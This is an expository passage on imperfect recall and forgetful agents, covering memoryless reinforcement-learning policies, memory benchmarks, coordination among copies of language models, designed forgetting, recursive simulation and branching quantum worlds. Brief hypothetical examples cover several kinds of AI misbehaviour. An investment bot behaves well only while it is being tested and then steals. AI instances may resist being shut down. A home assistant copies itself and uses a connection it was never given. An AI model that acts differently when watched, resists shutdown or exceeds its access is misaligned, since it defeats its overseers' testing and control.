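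As of late 2025, the leading methods for grouping hands still discarded all history, which *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) treats as a critical limitation. Newer poker programs often use a deep neural network that learns which hands are alike. According to Fu and colleagues, these programs have not surpassed Libratus, partly because the network has to learn to represent hands and to play them at the same time.

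## Train agents with little or no memory

The designers of a poker program know the whole game tree before they decide what the program should forget. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent usually starts without a game tree and learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Its designer still decides what it remembers from one action to the next, and so which moments it can tell apart.

### Acting on the current observation

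The usual model for such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The world is in one of several states. At each step the agent gets an observation, which may not reveal the state, and chooses an action. The current state and action alone determine the payoff and the probabilities of the next state.

A *memoryless policy* chooses an action, or a probability distribution over actions, from the current observation alone. All moments at which the agent sees the same thing therefore belong to one information set, however far apart they are. A robot that sees "corridor" at steps 3 and 9 passes through the same information set twice and can't tell which visit it is on, like the absentminded driver.

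Giving an agent little or no memory does no harm if each observation reveals the state, because the future then depends only on what the agent can see. In that case, some memoryless policy is optimal, and it doesn't need to randomise. Lack of memory becomes a problem when two states look alike but require different actions.

### Two states that look alike

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that give the agent the same observation. Going left is correct in the first state, and going right is correct in the second. A correct move earns a reward of 1 and takes the agent to the other state, while a wrong move earns −1 and leaves the agent where it is.

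An agent that always goes left is correct at most once. It then stays in the second state and loses 1 at every step, so its long-run average is −1. Always going right gives the same average.

Suppose the agent goes left with probability p. After any left move it is in the second state, whether the move was correct or not, and after any right move it is in the first. It therefore spends a share p of its time in the second state. Its expected payoff per step is 2p − 1 in the first state and 1 − 2p in the second, which gives an average of

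(1 − p)(2p − 1) + p(1 − 2p) = −(1 − 2p)².

It does best by tossing a fair coin, which gives an average of 0. Randomising helps here, as it helps the driver, because the agent meets the same information set more than once.

Remembering one bit helps much more. An agent that remembers its last move knows which state it is in, so it alternates and earns 1 at every step after at most one mistake. If the payoffs were 100 and −100, the bit would add 100 per step. Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing two states can reduce an agent's reward by any amount.

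### What goes wrong in learning

Many learning methods estimate the *value* of each state, which is the total payoff the agent can expect from there on, with later payoffs usually counting for less. An agent that can't see the state can only keep one value for each observation. Singh and colleagues define this as the average value of the states that produce the observation, weighted by how often the agent is in each state when it sees that observation. The weights depend on the number of visits, as in thirding, and they change with the policy, as the driver's credences do.

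*Temporal-difference learning* doesn't generally find these averages. After each step, it moves its estimate for the last observation towards the payoff just received plus the estimate for the next observation. Suppose two distinguishable places, visited equally often, lead to different states that look alike. The agent goes on to receive 2 from one state and nothing from the other. The shared observation gets a value of 1, so the method also assigns 1 to both earlier places, although one is worth 2 and the other 0 (ignoring any discount for delay). Methods that use the actual total from a completed run don't make this mistake.

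*Q-learning*, which estimates a value for each action, has a further problem because it looks for a single best action. In the two-state example, an agent that tosses a coin while it learns finds that both actions are worth 0, so Q-learning gives it no reason to prefer the coin to always going left, which averages −1. If it goes left 60 percent of the time, it is in the second state 60 percent of the time, and going right looks better by 0.4 a step. Once it mostly goes right, going left looks better, so it has no stable plan to settle on, like a driver who has no coin. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, mention simple environments that make Q-learning oscillate.

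These failures arise because the *Bellman optimality equation* no longer holds. When the agent sees the state, the value of a state equals the best available sum of immediate payoff and discounted value of the next state, so the agent can improve its choice in each state separately. When states look alike, changing the policy changes both the values of the states and how often the agent is in each one. Improving the choice at one observation can then lower the value of another.

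The best memoryless policy can depend on where the agent starts. Suppose the two-state agent starts in the first state and each payoff counts half as much as the one before it. Its first move is worth 2p − 1 on average, and all later moves together are worth −(1 − 2p)², because their weights of ½, ¼ and so on add up to 1. The total is greatest at p = ¾. If the agent starts in the second state, the best p is ¼. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend judging policies by their average payoff per step, which doesn't depend on the start if the agent can always get from any state to any other. They admit that their definition of the best policy is somewhat arbitrary, since only the saving in computation justifies ruling out memory.

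### Finding the best memoryless policy

In a problem from Kaelbling and colleagues' survey, an agent trying to get from an office to a printer may end up in either of two places that look like "hall" but need different moves. Any memoryless rule that always makes the same move in "hall" takes infinitely many steps on average, because the agent sometimes gets stuck. The best random memoryless rule is to go east with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.59, and west otherwise.

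Michael Littman showed in 1994 that deciding whether a deterministic memoryless rule can reach a target is NP-complete. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, prove that random rules are hard to optimise even for a *blind* agent, which sees nothing and chooses actions with the same probabilities at every step. Their proof in effect uses a game on a network in which every node has three neighbours. At each step the agent names a node, and it gets a penalty of 1 if it names the same node as last time or one of that node's neighbours. An agent that remembers its last choice can avoid every penalty by alternating between two nodes that aren't neighbours.

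The blind agent does best by choosing uniformly at random from the largest set of points in which no two are neighbours. If the set has k points, the agent is penalized only when it picks the same point twice, which happens 1/k of the time. The best lottery therefore reveals the size of that set, which is NP-hard to find, so finding the best lottery is NP-hard too. If the agent had to pick one fixed action, a computer could simply try each of them.

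More memory doesn't make the computation easier. A computer can quickly find the best plan for a tree with perfect recall, but a POMDP is a short description of a tree that may go on forever. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) considers whether an agent can reach a target state with probability arbitrarily close to 1. This problem is NP-complete when the agent has a small, fixed amount of memory, but undecidable when memory is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm answers every case correctly.

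| Is there a policy that reaches the target... | Any amount of memory | Fixed amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
| with probability 1? | solvable, but can take exponential time | NP-complete |
| with probability as close to 1 as one likes? | undecidable | NP-complete |
| with at least a given probability? | undecidable | complete for the existential theory of the reals |

The first two rows differ because an endless problem may have no best policy. In an example from the same paper, an agent that sees nothing can wait or commit. Waiting may move it from a bad state to a good one. Committing reaches the target from the good state but fails forever from the bad one. If each wait in the bad state moves the agent with probability ½, and the agent commits with probability ε at each step, it succeeds with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is 0.98 for ε = 0.01 and 0.998 for ε = 0.001. A smaller ε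 is always better as long as it stays above 0, but an agent with ε = 0 never commits and so never succeeds.

The number of states that look alike determines how complicated the search is. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) shows that the discounted payoff is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities. If the agent changes its lottery at only one observation, the degree of these polynomials is at most the number of states that can produce that observation. When only one state can produce it, moving probability from one action to another always raises the payoff, always lowers it or never changes it, so some fixed action is best. More generally, *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (Montúfar and Rauh, 2017) proves that an agent never needs to randomise among more than k actions at an observation that fits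 k states.

With more look-alike states, the payoff can have several peaks. Müller and Montúfar construct problems in which a blind agent with two actions has one local peak at always taking the first action and another at always taking the second. An agent that learns by small improvements can stop at the lower peak. Under mild conditions, this doesn't happen to an agent that sees the state. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) describes a method that improves a fixed memoryless rule one stage at a time and never makes it worse, but the method guarantees only a local optimum.

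### Adding memory

Each way of adding memory splits the memoryless agent's information sets differently. A *finite-state controller* has a fixed number of memory states. One rule uses the memory state and the observation to choose an action, and another updates the memory state after each step. With m memory states, each original information set splits into at most m parts. The two-state problem needs only two memory states, one for "went left" and one for "went right". An agent with a finite-state controller can still be absentminded, because it can return to the same observation in the same memory state. Müller and Montúfar point out that a finite-memory policy is a memoryless policy in a larger problem whose states include the memory, so local peaks remain and searching for the best policy is still hard.

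A *window* of recent observations lets an agent tell apart moments whose recent histories differ. Agents trained to play Atari games usually see the last four frames, which show how things are moving. In the two-state problem, all the observations are the same, so the window has to include the agent's own moves. A window can't separate moments that differ only in something older, and the number of possible windows grows quickly with their length. With 10 observations and 4 actions, there are 40⁵, or about 100 million, possible records of the last five steps.

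A *recurrent* neural network doesn't fix the length in advance. It updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, with each new observation. It can distinguish any two moments whose histories leave different hidden states, and training shapes which differences survive. A *transformer* instead uses attention to look back over a stretch of past inputs, so it can distinguish any histories that differ within that stretch. However, doubling the stretch roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason transformers have had only a modest impact in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) gives another reason, citing a 2023 finding by Ni and colleagues that transformers remember well but don't correctly work out which past action earned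 a payoff.

An agent can also write notes to itself. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) gave a memoryless learner a few bits that it could set and clear, and showed it those bits along with each observation. In one of their tasks, a cart drives back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point, and can't see on the way whether it is loaded. It needs only one bit, which it sets when unloading and clears when loading. It drives right when the bit is set and left when it is clear. The bit splits each information set along the route into "loaded" and "empty".

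If an agent writes each bit of its notes with a separate action, every note uses up a step. If it can write while it acts, each bit doubles the number of actions, so 4 ordinary actions and 8 bits make 1,024 combinations. Notes are also hard to learn, for the same reason that the forgetful player found it hard to match two picks. Writing a bit and reading it help only when the agent does both, so ignoring the bit is a stable plan even when changing both habits at once would be much better.

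### Benchmarks for memory

A high score on a task with hidden information doesn't show that the agent's memory was responsible. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walking robots with some of their readings hidden, and ran each experiment 30 times. On most of these tasks, recurrent agents that saw only part of the state beat memoryless agents that saw all of it. Remembering past readings couldn't have given the recurrent agents an advantage over agents that saw the full state, so something else about the recurrent networks must have helped.

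Tao and colleagues therefore call a task *memory improvable* only if agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less, other things being roughly equal. They illustrate the levels of information with Battleship on a 5 × 5 grid. At the lowest level, the agent sees only whether its last shot hit. At the next, it sees every earlier hit and miss, so it has nothing left to remember. At the highest, it also sees the ships. An agent with good memory should be able to move from the first level to the second, but often can't reach the third. Their benchmark, POBAX, includes only tasks that pass this test, with recommended settings for each. The settings matter because the network's width and the number of copies of the task run in parallel also changed the scores.

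The type of memory can matter as much as having one. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) compares a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common recurrent network, with a transformer and a newer "state-space" memory in a simulated walker whose observations flicker. All three had a hidden state of 1,024 numbers. The agent combines two networks. Using one of the other memories in a single network worked reasonably well, but training collapsed when neither network used a GRU.

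Having a memory may matter more than training it. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave agents recurrent networks whose random connections stayed fixed, so the agents learned only how to use what the networks stored. The table compares the number of adjustable parameters for two learning algorithms and two kinds of network, the GRU and the simpler linear recurrent unit (LRU).

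| Algorithm and network | Whole agent trained | Recurrent part frozen | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQN with GRU | 1,119,746 | 331,778 | 70% |
| PQN with LRU | 858,114 | 331,778 | 61% |
| PPO with GRU | 1,385,221 | 597,253 | 57% |
| PPO with LRU | 1,123,589 | 597,253 | 47% |

To see why this can work, suppose a unit stores a number that starts at 0. At each step, it halves the number and adds half of the new input, which is 0 or 1. The inputs 1, 0, 0 leave the number at 0.125, and the inputs 0, 0, 1 leave it at 0.5. Different histories of the same length always leave different numbers, so the unit splits the information sets before any learning. But an input from 20 steps ago changes the number by only about half a millionth. To use older inputs, a network needs some units in which inputs fade more slowly.

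Wang and colleagues found that frozen networks could recall information over hundreds of steps in a delayed-recall task run with five random starts. They also tested frozen networks on control tasks in which the agent sees images, and on 18 environments from POPGym, a collection of tasks that require memory, with ten random starts each. Frozen networks generally matched trained ones, with modest losses in a few cases. The recall task is the clearest evidence because an agent can't succeed at it without memory. In some control tasks, frozen networks may have matched trained ones because of the other advantages of recurrent networks that Tao and colleagues noticed. In an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite, however, agents with frozen recurrent networks failed on three tasks, two of which required counting.

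## Apply the method to AI systems that forget or run in many copies

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless its developers add a way to store notes. The same model answers many people at once, and developers sometimes fork a run, copying everything up to some point and letting several copies continue separately. Privacy rules may require a system to delete what it has learned about someone. In each case the system may have to choose without knowing what moment it is or which copy it is. These cases are easier to model than human forgetting because, as Tewolde and colleagues noted in 2023, the designers know what an AI agent will remember.

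### Drawing the information sets

Suppose a company's staff share one model, and its goal is to do as well as possible across all its conversations. On Monday and on Tuesday, someone opens a conversation with the same words. If the model sees only those words, the two moments belong to one information set. A single run of events passes through that set twice, so the model is absentminded, like the driver. Putting the date in the prompt would place the two moments in different information sets.

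If Tuesday's message is different from Monday's, the model can't confuse the two conversations, but it has still forgotten, in the ordinary sense, what it learned or did on Monday.

Simultaneous conversations produce the same trees, because game theorists draw simultaneous choices one after the other and stipulate that the second chooser can't see the first choice. Two copies that receive identical text are then two points on one path, in one information set. If the copies receive different text, they are like bridge partners, who want the same thing but can't show each other their cards.

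When a run forks, every copy remembers what happened before the fork, so the run could have made a plan then, as Beauty can on Sunday. The copies stay in one information set until something separates them, such as a random choice of words or a different search result.

| Feature of the system | Moments it can't tell apart | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| No memory between conversations, same opening text | Every conversation that opens with that text | Absentmindedness |
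| Many users at once, writing different things | One user's conversation, whatever the others contain | Team without communication |
| Forked run, identical copies | The moment after the fork in every copy | Absentmindedness, with an earlier chance to plan |
| Forked run, numbered copies | One copy's moment, whatever the others do | Team without communication |
| Deleted records, no count of past cases | All moments with the same remaining records | Absentmindedness |
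| Deleted records, with a count | Moments with the same count and remaining records | Ordinary forgetting |

### Ten copies and ten tasks

Suppose a developer forks a run into ten identical copies to do ten tasks. Each copy picks one task without contacting the others. If two copies pick the same task, one of them wastes its effort, so the developer wants the copies to cover as many different tasks as possible.

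If the copies follow a fixed rule, such as "take the first task on the list", they all do the same task. If each copy instead picks one of the ten tasks at random, with equal probability, it misses a given task with probability 9/10, so all ten copies miss that task with probability (9/10)¹⁰, or about 0.35. On average they cover 10 × 0.65, or about 6.5 tasks. No other lottery does better, but the chance that this one covers all ten tasks is only about 1 in 2,800.

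CDT and EDT agree on the even lottery. Under CDT, a copy that expects the others to favour some tasks prefers the task they favour least, so only the even lottery is stable. Under EDT, a copy compares lotteries that all ten would use and finds the even one best. If the copies can't randomise, CDT gives them no stable rule, and EDT is indifferent among the ten rules that each assign every copy to the same task.

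Now the developer numbers the copies from 1 to 10 and tells each one to take the task with its own number. The numbers split one information set into ten, so the copies cover every task without randomising. Labels that only partly separate the copies help much less. The table assumes that groups of copies with the same label divide the tasks between them as well as they can, and that each copy then picks at random from its group's share.

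| What distinguishes the copies | Tasks covered on average |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and they follow a fixed rule | 1 |
| Nothing, but each picks at random | 6.5 |
| Two labels, five copies each | 6.7 |
| Five labels, two copies each | 7.5 |
| Ten numbers | 10 |

Random numbers are a weaker substitute for assigned ones. Zhang (2026) notes in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* that a random value doesn't separate identical agents, such as copies of one AI model started from the same prompt, if they all see it. If each agent draws its own number, two may draw the same one, and they need to communicate to find out. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method that uses one round of messages. Each agent broadcasts a random string, and if the strings all differ, their order gives every agent a place.

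The advice reverses when the copies need to agree. If all ten have to choose the same file format from a list of ten, the fixed rule always works, while random choice works on average once in a billion attempts. A developer therefore has to know, for each decision, whether the copies should differ or match, and number them only when they should differ.

### What copies of language models do

Experiments with real models show the same asymmetry. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter or a city. When players were rewarded for matching, two copies of the same model matched 72 percent of the time and two people 31 percent. When players were rewarded for giving different answers, copies still matched 27 percent of the time and people 3.5 percent. Two players who each pick a letter at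 random match about 4 percent of the time.

The models' written reasoning often contained the right strategy for differing, choosing something obscure, but this doesn't help if both copies choose the same obscure answer. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, made copies match less often in both games. This helped in the game where they had to differ and hurt in the one where they had to match. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy made little difference on average.

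Labels help only if the copies know which action goes with each label. In an experiment in *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies had ten steps to collect eight balls, and a ball counted only if exactly one copy reached for it. At temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer, the copies never finished, because after each collision both revised their choices in the same way and collided again. Naming one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the names didn't tell either copy which balls to take. Asking each copy to predict what the other would do helped somewhat, but the predictions were right only about 30 percent of the time. Across all of the study's ball-collecting and similar tasks, the success rate was 71.1 percent when the copies were told to predict each other, and 99.6 percent when they were told to work out a division of labour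 from the scene and take the part that matched their role.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-shot games with copies of themselves, without communicating. They scored each result from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a standard equilibrium between independent players. In games that reward different choices, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5, but GPT-5.6 Luna, one of two larger commercial models, scored at least 0.86. In a simple game of this kind, two copies that choose at random with the same probabilities can't score above 0, so Luna's copies must have used some difference between them, most likely that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2.

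Without a label to tell them apart, identical copies need randomness to choose differently, and language models are bad at producing it. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, told four models to choose an answer with a stated probability. All four returned the more probable answer every time, although two had calculated the probability correctly. In some replies, the model explained that it had no random number generator.

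Wang then arranged 81 copies of each model in a grid where each had six neighbours and took one of three roles. Neighbours with the same role were in conflict. The copies had no memory, saw only their neighbours and could roll a die with weights they chose. After 40 rounds, three models still had 17, 17 and 22 conflicts, because no copy could reduce the number by changing only its own role. Claude Opus 5.5 removed every conflict in 22 rounds, and in 34 from a second starting arrangement. It sometimes rolled the die when it was stuck, and explained that if the neighbour in conflict reasoned the same way and both kept their roles, the conflict would remain. The evidence is thin, with two runs of this model and one of each of the others, but it shows that a model can recognise when identical reasoning is the problem.

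### Copies that are not quite alike

A single information set represents copies that receive exactly the same input. Deployed copies often receive different inputs, because developers write different instructions for different products and users write in different languages. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether instances of one model would settle on the same convention when the task favoured no particular one. They chose inconsistently, and each justified its choice as the "natural" one. When the input differs even slightly, the modeller should draw separate information sets and check whether the copies choose alike.

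Random differences between copies' answers are less of a problem if the copies sample from the same probabilities, because those probabilities are a behaviour strategy, which the tree already allows for. But a model that reasons in writing reads its own earlier words, so an early random difference can put two copies in different information sets by the time they choose.

Similarity also matters for EDT, but it should be measured by how much a copy's choice changes the probability it should give to the other's choice, not by how often the copies agree. Suppose two copies each answer "London" 85 percent of the time and otherwise choose among many other cities, with separate random draws. They agree about 72 percent of the time, but if a copy already knows these probabilities, its own answer gives it no evidence about the other's. In the example where each copy can send a million dollars to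 the other or take a thousand, sending is better under EDT if it raises the probability that the other sends by more than 1 in 1,000.

Instances of different models have less in common than copies of one model. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested models on a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation gives the best outcome, but only if the others cooperate too. Without messages, models from the same family cooperated 52.2 percent of the time, and groups drawn from four families never did. With messages, models from the same family always cooperated. Agents that can talk usually do better by sending a short message than by relying on similarity.

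### Choosing what a system forgets

Designers sometimes want a system to forget, and then have to work out what is lost. In the 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues describe a recommendation system that runs on many phones and contacts its developers only once a day. The developers want to learn which content people like. If every phone follows the same fixed rule, every user sees the same thing and the developers learn little, so each phone should randomise.

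They also use Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of a driver assistant that takes over when the driver makes a major error but is not allowed to store information about the driver. Suppose half of drivers are careful and make one major error a year, and the other half are careless and make three. Every driver makes at least one, so this is Sleeping Beauty with three wakings on tails. When the assistant takes over, thirding gives a credence of 3/4 that the driver is careless, and halving gives 1/2.

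Suppose keeping control for the rest of the trip is worth 2 with a careless driver and −3 with a careful one, and doesn't affect later trips. Under CDT with thirding, keeping control is worth ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 3 = 0.75, so the assistant keeps control. This agrees with the best plan, since keeping control every time earns an average of ½ × 6 − ½ × 3 = 1.5 per driver each year. Under CDT with halving, keeping control seems to be worth −0.5, so the assistant hands back control and gives up the average gain of 1.5.

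The system that looks for blood donors faces the ten-copies problem, except that one system makes the choices one after another. Suppose one of ten candidates is suitable and the system can question ten people. If it remembers whom it has questioned, it is sure to find the donor. If it deletes everything about people it turns down and picks at random, it may question the same person twice, and it finds the donor with probability 0.65. It could avoid repeats by always following the same order and keeping a count of its attempts, but from a count of four it could infer that the first four people were unsuitable, which is the information it was supposed to delete.

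*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of forgetting as the agent's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. If the agent is the only player, memory never lowers the payoff of its best plan, because it can ignore what it remembers. The ratio is 16 for the agent that wins only by choosing left, left, right, right, and 1,024 if it must instead choose five lefts followed by five rights.

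Berker and colleagues also prove that if the tree has no chance moves and no absentmindedness, memory does not raise a lone agent's best payoff, because the agent can carry out a fixed plan without remembering its earlier moves. A designer can therefore delete records without lowering the best payoff if the system always knows what stage it has reached and has received no useful information along the way. But an agent that settles for a stable plan instead of the best one can do worse with memory, because the extra information sets can create new, bad stable plans.

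Memory can also hurt an agent when other people respond to the fact that it has memory. In another example from the same paper, Alice considers letting an investment bot manage her money after a free trial. If the bot misbehaves in the trial, the game ends and it earns nothing. Suppose it earns 2 if it is honest throughout and 3 if it steals the money after the trial. A bot that can tell the trial from real use behaves well in the trial and then steals, so Alice doesn't hire it and it earns nothing. A bot that can't tell them apart has to steal with the same probability q in both. Its expected earnings are 2(1 − q)² + 3q(1 − q), which is greatest at q = 0, so it is honest and Alice can trust it.

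*Conditional Recall* describes a seller who earns more by forgetting. A customer wants one pill a day for two days and values each pill at the same amount. The seller knows only that this amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller who remembers the first day charges 0.30, then 0.60 if the customer bought and 0.30 again if not. Customers who value a pill at between 0.30 and 0.60 foresee this and wait until the second day to buy. The seller earns 0.90 from the top 40 percent of customers, 0.30 from the next 30 percent and nothing from the rest, an average of 0.45 per customer. A seller who forgets the customer overnight charges 0.50 on both days and earns 1 from half of the customers, an average of 0.50.

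This works only if the customer believes that the seller will forget. *Conditional Recall* proposes to run the seller's program in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The customer could then check that the program deletes its records. But researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by measuring timing and patterns of memory use. The proof also covers only the protected program, so it can't rule out that the seller keeps a list of purchases elsewhere.

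### Agents that watch simulations of themselves

Software can also be unsure whether another party is simulating it, as in Newcomb's problem. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses this uncertainty to get cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two AI agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Before they choose, a device simulates their meeting and shows them the result. One simulation doesn't help, because agents who have watched it know that they are real and have no reason to cooperate.

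The device therefore also simulates itself. Before each meeting, real or simulated, it runs a simulation of the whole arrangement with probability p, and otherwise makes the agents choose immediately. If p is 0.99, an agent might watch 40 nested simulations and then have to choose, without knowing whether another pair of agents is watching it. Only the real choices have payoffs, and simulated agents care only about what happens in reality.

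Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen someone defect. An agent that has seen only cooperation has credence p that it is in a simulation. If it cooperates, the real payoff will be 3. If it defects and is real, it gets 5. If it defects and is simulated, the agents at the levels above it see the defection and defect too, so the real payoff is 2. The expected payoff from defecting is therefore 5(1 − p) + 2p, which is below 3 when p is above 2/3. With p = 0.99, it is 2.03.

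Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with probability p of another round after each one. The deepest simulation finishes first and corresponds to round one, and reality corresponds to the last round. The probability that reality has exactly k simulations beneath it is pᵏ(1 − p), which is also the weight of round k + 1 in the average payoff of the repeated game. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both settings.

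Thirders and double halvers get the same result. Only one pair of agents in the nest has seen exactly 40 simulations, so no path reaches the same choice twice, and both rules give the same credences (single halving gives different ones). The result also holds under CDT. A simulated defection causes the agents above to defect, so an agent following CDT has the same reason to cooperate as one following EDT.

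The equivalence also carries over the drawbacks of repeated games. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and one agent can force the other to accept an unfair share by threatening to defect. The method also works only if someone can run the agents' programs and the agents can't tell when they are being simulated. Tests that an agent can't tell from real use have the same structure, because its choice in the test can affect what happens in real use.

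### How many agents there are

Modelling many copies as one forgetful agent assumes that the copies want the same thing. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask when that assumption holds, because assigning legal responsibility depends on the answer. In their opening story, a home assistant makes 17 copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, and the copies work with several companies' models. Three months later, the owner learns that the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision or how many agents were involved.

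Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should count agents by their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so that Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, and the law has to treat the twins as two agents. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets her way, Anna will happily confess to protect Betty, and the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

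On this view, the model, the running instance and the single conversation are all possible units, and none is always right. If two instances of one model negotiate, one for a buyer and one for a seller, they run the same program but have opposite goals, so the tree needs two players. Instances of different models that pursue one goal together may count as a single team. The unit also affects safety measures. If all instances of a model share a goal, a conversation has little reason to resist being closed, because the others can still pursue that goal. If each conversation has its own goal, promising to preserve the model's weights doesn't remove any reason it has to resist. In Hao and Ho's experiments, training changed what models identified with, which suggests that developers can partly choose the unit.

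Because nobody can read an AI system's goals directly, Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and face lawsuits, and an action would count as its own only with its digital certificate. Its AI managers would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since others might waste the A-corp's resources. A-corps that shared control carelessly would tend to run out of money, so over time each surviving A-corp should behave like one agent. Nobody has tested this prediction. The proposal also requires the law to make A-corps compulsory, because people who might face liability have reason to keep their systems hard to trace.

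## Apply the method to branching worlds in quantum mechanics

When a developer forks a run, the copies can't tell at first which of them they are. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, people are copied in much the same way whenever someone makes a measurement. The physicist Hugh Everett proposed this interpretation in the 1950s.

### Why a probability of 2/3 is puzzling

Quantum mechanics describes a particle with a *wave function*, which can combine several states. For example, a particle's spin can be in a combination of "up" and "down". Each state in the combination has a number called its *amplitude*. Under the *Born rule*, the probability of seeing an outcome is the square of the absolute value of its amplitude. If "up" has an amplitude of √(2/3), a detector shows "up" with probability 2/3. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, note that experiments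 have confirmed the rule's predictions, in some cases to 13 decimal places.

In the textbook account, a measurement makes the wave function collapse at random to one outcome. Everett dropped the collapse, so the Schrödinger equation, which involves no chance, also governs the detector and the person reading it. They then become part of the combination of up and down. One part contains a detector that reads "up" and an observer who sees that reading, and the other contains the same for "down". Traces of the result spread through the surroundings, a process called *decoherence*, and after that the parts barely affect each other. Each part is in effect a separate world, or *branch*, and its squared amplitude is its *weight*.

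An observer, Alice, who knows all this can be sure before the measurement that one of her successors will see up and another will see down, so it is hard to see what could have a probability of 2/3. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, calls this the incoherence problem. Even if it can be solved, there is also the quantitative problem of explaining why the probabilities should be squared amplitudes and not, say, equal for each branch.

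### After the branching and before the look

The physicist Lev Vaidman pointed out that Alice does have something to be uncertain about after the branches separate and before she looks at the detector. There are then two copies of her in the same state of mind, and neither knows which branch it is on. In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), Sebens and Carroll argue that this happens in practically every measurement. The branches separate in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a thought takes the brain tens of milliseconds.

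This requires the whole world to branch at once, including Alice, even though her body is still the same on both branches. The philosopher David Wallace prefers to say that she doesn't branch until the result reaches her. On Sebens and Carroll's view, quantum events in the Andromeda galaxy constantly divide people on Earth. They consider this strange but harmless.

Elga's rule for Dr. Evil assigns equal credence to each duplicate, which suggests that Alice should count branches. Suppose the two results of her measurement, up and down, have equal weights. If the result is up, Bob's device then measures a second particle, also with equal weights. Alice has not looked at anything. The second measurement increases the number of copies of her from two to three, on branches with weights of ¼, ¼ and ½. Under the Born rule, her credence in down stays at ½. If she counts branches, it falls to ⅓, although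 nothing has happened to her or her detector.

Another problem with counting branches is that decoherence doesn't produce a definite number of them. The total weight of the branches with a given outcome is much better defined.

In *All is Psi* (2016), Vaidman calls the weight of a world its "measure of existence" and postulates that an experimenter should bet in proportion to it. Sebens and Carroll try to derive the rule instead.

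### From equal branches to weights of 1/3 and 2/3

Their derivation depends on the *Epistemic Separability Principle*. In its quantum form, Alice's credence about what a detector shows may depend only on the combined state of herself and that detector.

Suppose that up and down have equal weights, and that a computer shows a heart on a second screen for one result and a diamond for the other. Someone could have programmed it to show the heart for up and the diamond for down, or the reverse.

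| Program | Branch with weight ½ | Branch with weight ½ |
|---|---|---|
| A | up, heart | down, diamond |
| B | up, diamond | down, heart |

1. The state of Alice and the detector is the same under both programs, so down has the same probability under A as under B.
2. The state of Alice and the second screen is also the same under both, so heart has the same probability under A as under B.
3. Under A, heart appears on the up branch, so heart and up have the same probability. Under B, heart appears on the down branch, so heart and down have the same probability.

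Therefore, up is as likely as heart under A, heart is as likely under A as under B, heart is as likely as down under B, and down is as likely under B as under A. Up and down are thus equally likely under A, so each has probability ½.

Now suppose that up has weight 2/3 and down has weight 1/3. Some event in the surroundings splits the up branch into two equal parts. The squares come from the Schrödinger equation, which keeps the sum of the squared amplitudes constant, so each part has weight 1/3 and amplitude √(1/3). There are now three branches of equal weight, and a third screen shows a club or a spade.

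| Program | Weight 1/3 | Weight 1/3 | Weight 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | up, diamond, club | up, heart, spade | down, heart, club |
| D | up, heart, club | up, heart, club | down, diamond, spade |

The detector and each screen, taken one at a time, are in the same state under C as under D, so down, diamond and spade each have the same probability under both. Under D all three appear only on the last branch, so they are equally likely. They must then be equally likely under C, where they mark three different branches. Each of those branches has probability 1/3, so up has probability 2/3.

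The separability principle lets Alice compare the programs, and it also ensures that splitting the up branch doesn't change her credence in up. Someone who counts branches denies that her credence should stay the same.

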